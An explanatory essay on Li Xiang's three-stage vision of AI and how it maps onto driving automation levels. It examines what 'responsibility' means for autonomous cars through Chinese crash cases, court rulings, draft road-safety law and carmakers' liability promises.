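Li Xiang called the first stage "enhancing my abilities" (增强我的能力), in which AI helps but the person makes the final decision. His example was L3 driving, where he thought somebody still had to sit in the car, supervise it and step in as a last resort. According to the transcript on Sina, he said AI was not yet capable enough, so "the one responsible is me" (负责任的是我).

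At the second stage, "becoming my assistant", a person gives AI one task or several in a row, and AI completes them alone and "bears responsibility for the result" (对结果承担责任). Li Xiang imagined telling an L4 car to fetch his child from school. It would drive there empty, recognise the child's face and open the door. He expected AI to spread widely at this stage, which he compared to the iPhone 4. Carmakers would reach this stage only with L4, and none had yet.

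Li Xiang named the last stage the "silicon-based family member" (硅基家人). This AI runs the household on its own initiative and knows the children and the family's friends, perhaps better than he does. It would carry on his memories after his death. He believed that he and his team could build it within their lifetimes.

### How the stages match the levels

| Stage (December 2024) | Who decides what to do | Who is responsible, according to Li Xiang | Closest level (May 2025) |
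|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing my abilities | The person | The person | Information tool or assistant tool |
| Becoming my assistant | The person sets the task; AI works out how to do it | AI | Production tool |
| Silicon-based family member | AI | He did not say | None |

The last column is an interpretation. Li Fusheng's report of the May interview mentions neither AGI nor the stages, and Li Xiang doesn't seem to have connected the two schemes in public. The best evidence that they belong together is that Li Xiang used the word "agent" in both. In December he said that "becoming my assistant" was the stage people meant when they talked about agents, and in May his benchmark was whether an AI agent could replace a human.

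The schemes differ at both ends. In May, Li Xiang separated looking things up from helping with a task, which fit his complaint about the apps of the time. He also left out the family member. His benchmark would be hard to apply to a family member, because nobody hires one, so there is no professional to compare it with.

He also left out responsibility. A system that equaled a professional's work but left its user responsible for every mistake could meet the May benchmark, but it would not meet the December description.

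### Does autonomous work require AGI?

Li Xiang's stages depend on how independently AI works, not on how many kinds of task it can do. A system can therefore reach the "becoming my assistant" stage, as a production tool can, without being AGI in the usual sense.

Li had a reason to expect independence and broad ability to arrive together. He argued that end-to-end driving systems rely on compressed memories of earlier driving, but that to reach L4 a car must understand what is happening around it. This takes the kind of strong cognitive ability that language models were developing. Language models in turn need to learn about three-dimensional space, because pictures alone can't reproduce the physical world. He concluded that the two technologies would merge into one vision-language-action model. According to Sina, he said in March 2025 that L4 also depended on computing power, model size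 and speed, and that the final aim was an AI model that thinks, works and communicates like a person.

Waymo's and Baidu's driverless taxis are a problem for this argument, since they can't do any other job. The argument is more plausible for a family car, which will encounter more situations its engineers didn't prepare it for. But Li Xiang called the car the simplest kind of robot. It doesn't have to touch anything, roads and signs follow standards, and the people using them have learned the rules. He added that if AI can't manage a car, other robots will remain very limited. On that view, L4 is an early test on the way to AGI, and most of the difficulty would remain after passing it.

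### Why the description of L3 matters

Li Xiang's phrase for L3, "supervised autonomous driving", fits L2 better. His description in March 2025 was closer to the standard. He said an L3 car drives itself in particular settings and needs human supervision in complex traffic.

Whether a system is L2 or L3 affects who is at fault in a crash. Suppose a car in a motorway jam runs into a stationary van without first asking the driver to take over. At L2 the driver should have been watching and should have braked, but at L3 the driver was free to look away, so it would be unfair to blame them for not seeing the van. Li Xiang placed L3 among the systems for which "the one responsible is me", which leaves responsibility with the driver even though the standard definition of L3 gives good reason to move it to the manufacturer.

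### Three meanings of "responsible"

When Li Xiang says that AI will bear responsibility for the result, he could mean that it does the task reliably, pays for any harm, or deserves the blame when something goes wrong. People usually talk about these together, but each can fall on a different person even when no AI is involved.

Suppose a family hires a driver to fetch their daughter from school. The driver is reliable if she gets home safely every day without her parents checking. If he runs a red light and hits a cyclist, his employer or an insurer will usually pay most of the bill, because few drivers could afford it. But he is still to blame, and he may lose his licence or go to prison.

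Suppose an L4 car hits the cyclist on the same errand, with nobody inside. The car can be reliable in the same sense as the driver, and its record over millions of journeys would show how reliable it is. It can't pay, because it owns nothing, so the manufacturer, the owner or an insurer has to. It also makes no sense to punish a driving model. Engineers may deserve blame if they knew about a fault and released the software anyway, but if they took reasonable care, perhaps nobody is to blame.

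Li Xiang's description is therefore true of AI only if he means reliability. This is a weaker objection to production tools than it may seem, because a hired driver doesn't usually pay for the damage either, yet he clearly does the job. But someone has to be liable for the car, as an employer is for a driver. If the parents who send it to the school are still liable, they bear the same risk even though they no longer have to drive.

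### The Xiaomi crash and the rules for driver assistance

The fatal Xiaomi crash of March 2025 involved an L2 system. According to Gasgoo's *Two Companies Underwrite Risk, Industry Stays Silent*, the SU7 saloon failed to recognise a diversion around motorway construction work, and the system switched off just before the collision. The system was not reliable enough for that road, but an L2 driver is legally in charge the whole time, even when the software switches off. How much blame such a driver deserves depends on how much warning the system gave beforehand and what the company had led its customers to expect.

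That April, the industry ministry's demands about marketing addressed those expectations but left the driver responsible. In September, Xiaomi recalled more than 110,000 SU7s because some had trouble identifying extreme situations during assisted motorway driving. By recalling them, the company took responsibility for making the system more reliable, which is separate from compensating anyone for the crash.

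China's Supreme People's Court confirmed in an early 2026 ruling that whoever switches on driver assistance is still responsible for safety. In one case, a drunk driver had activated the system and moved to the passenger seat, and the courts convicted them of dangerous driving. In Li Xiang's terms, the driver had used an assistant tool as though it were a production tool.

### Chinese rules for automated driving

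A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which went to China's legislature on 25 August 2026, draws a distinction much like Li Xiang's. An automated car performs the whole driving task "in place of" the driver under set conditions, while an assistance function helps the driver with part of it. Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor, told China Youth Daily that a user with assistance is still driving, but the system drives an automated car, so it is no longer appropriate to hold its driver responsible for an accident.

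Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026) reports that the manufacturer or importer is responsible if an automated car breaks a traffic rule while its system is active. A company that thinks the system had nothing to do with the violation has to prove it. Cars running on driver assistance count as ordinary cars.

Under China's grading standard, automated driving begins at L3, but an L3 car still needs someone at the wheel who can take over. The manufacturer would therefore become responsible for the car's driving before the car could replace a professional driver. Li Xiang placed both changes at L4.

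The draft settles only part of the question. Zheng Fei, who advised the government on these provisions, told Yicai that they mainly cover how the authorities deal with traffic violations, and that compensation, product liability and criminal liability need further rules. Handovers are also unresolved, because a dangerous situation may develop while the system is driving and end in a crash just after the person takes over. The draft doesn't specify how long a driver should have to react. Zhang Li, a law professor at the same university, thinks it may be too early to add manufacturers and software developers to the rules on civil liability. Zhang sees making companies answer for violations more as a way to get them to improve their products than as a punishment. If that works, pressure on the company can improve how the model drives, much as fear of losing a licence makes a human driver more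 careful.

Somebody also has to establish whether the driver or the system was in control. Ji Xuehong, who researches the car industry, told National Business Daily that cars should keep tamper-proof records of whether the system was active and when the driver took over. Ji would put more of the burden of proof on the side with more information, which is usually the carmaker.

Few private cars have permission to drive at L3. On 15 December 2025 the ministry approved two models, one for traffic jams and one for motorways, in designated parts of Beijing and Chongqing. They came from Changan and BAIC, and a second round was under way in October 2026, according to 经济参考报's *L3准入试点扩容 多要素推动自动驾驶商业化落地* (2026). A mandatory safety standard for L3 and L4 will take effect on 1 July 2027. It covers driving, communication with the user and remote assistance, among other things, according to TechNode's *China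 makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). Li Auto was not among the first permit holders and does not appear to have announced a permit since.

### Which carmakers promise to pay

Some carmakers have accepted financial responsibility without waiting for the law. Mercedes-Benz was the first to promise this for an L3 system, according to Wanbo (2022). The promise was limited because the system didn't work at night, in rain or snow, or above 60 km/h.

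In May 2026, the Chinese carmaker BYD went further by covering an L2 system. If a car with one of its two better driver assistance packages causes an accident during city navigation, BYD pays the direct losses without limit and without a claim on the owner's insurance. Huawei's subsidiary Yinwang improved its cover in June. Gasgoo treats the two offers as much the same, but a blogger on Sina says Huawei's pays what the owner's insurance doesn't cover, up to a cap. The blogger clearly favours BYD, but gives specific terms, such as a limit of 100,000 yuan for damage to the car.

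BYD's cars are still assistant tools, even though BYD offers to pay for the system's mistakes. The offer applies only if the driver used the system according to the rules, which at L2 means supervising it. Criminal liability and penalty points also stay with the driver.

Still, an uncapped promise is some evidence of reliability, because it costs more the more crashes there are. Suppose a company covers a million cars that each travel 10,000 kilometres a year with the system on. If they cause one crash per million kilometres, at an average cost of 20,000 yuan, the company pays for 10,000 crashes a year, or 200 yuan per car. With ten times as many crashes, it would pay 2,000 yuan per car, which would be hard to dismiss as a marketing expense.

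Li Auto has not publicly made a comparable promise. According to Gasgoo, in July 2026 it was offering paid cover with a limit, and owners had to claim on their own insurance first. Gasgoo suggests that companies hold back because they sell too few cars to spread the risk, don't fully control software they buy from suppliers, or worry about gaps in the law. The first two reasons fit Li Auto poorly, since it has delivered more than 1.5 million cars and develops its own driving model and chip. Its recent losses may be a better explanation.

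A dispute showed how the company applies its position. On 7 August 2026, Zou, an owner from Dongguan, was driving in Sichuan with driver assistance on when the car crossed a solid line on a downhill stretch and hit an oncoming vehicle. 辽宁交通广播's *使用辅助驾驶撞车被认定全责，广东东莞一理想车主索赔5万元* (2026) reports that police attributed the crash to the car's driving system and held Zou fully responsible. Zou said he had kept his hands on the wheel and his eyes on the road, but he braked only when the cars collided.

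Zou asked for 50,000 yuan. Li Auto offered about 18,000 for towing and travel, and later said it could also cover two years of higher insurance premiums. It refused to pay for the car's lost value and called the driver the first person responsible, according to 经理人杂志's *理想车主辅助驾驶撞车定全责，索赔 5 万遭拒* (2026). A lawyer in the report agreed that an L2 driver is fully responsible for the accident, but said the manufacturer might still be liable if the system had a design defect or gave too little warning.

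Li Auto's answer was consistent with what Li Xiang had said in 2024 about systems that need supervision. It is less clear who he thinks should pay when a system no longer needs supervision. Gasgoo reports that in June 2026 he defined an "embodied AI vehicle" as one that protects human safety, completes tasks independently and is more efficient than people. The definition doesn't mention responsibility for the result.
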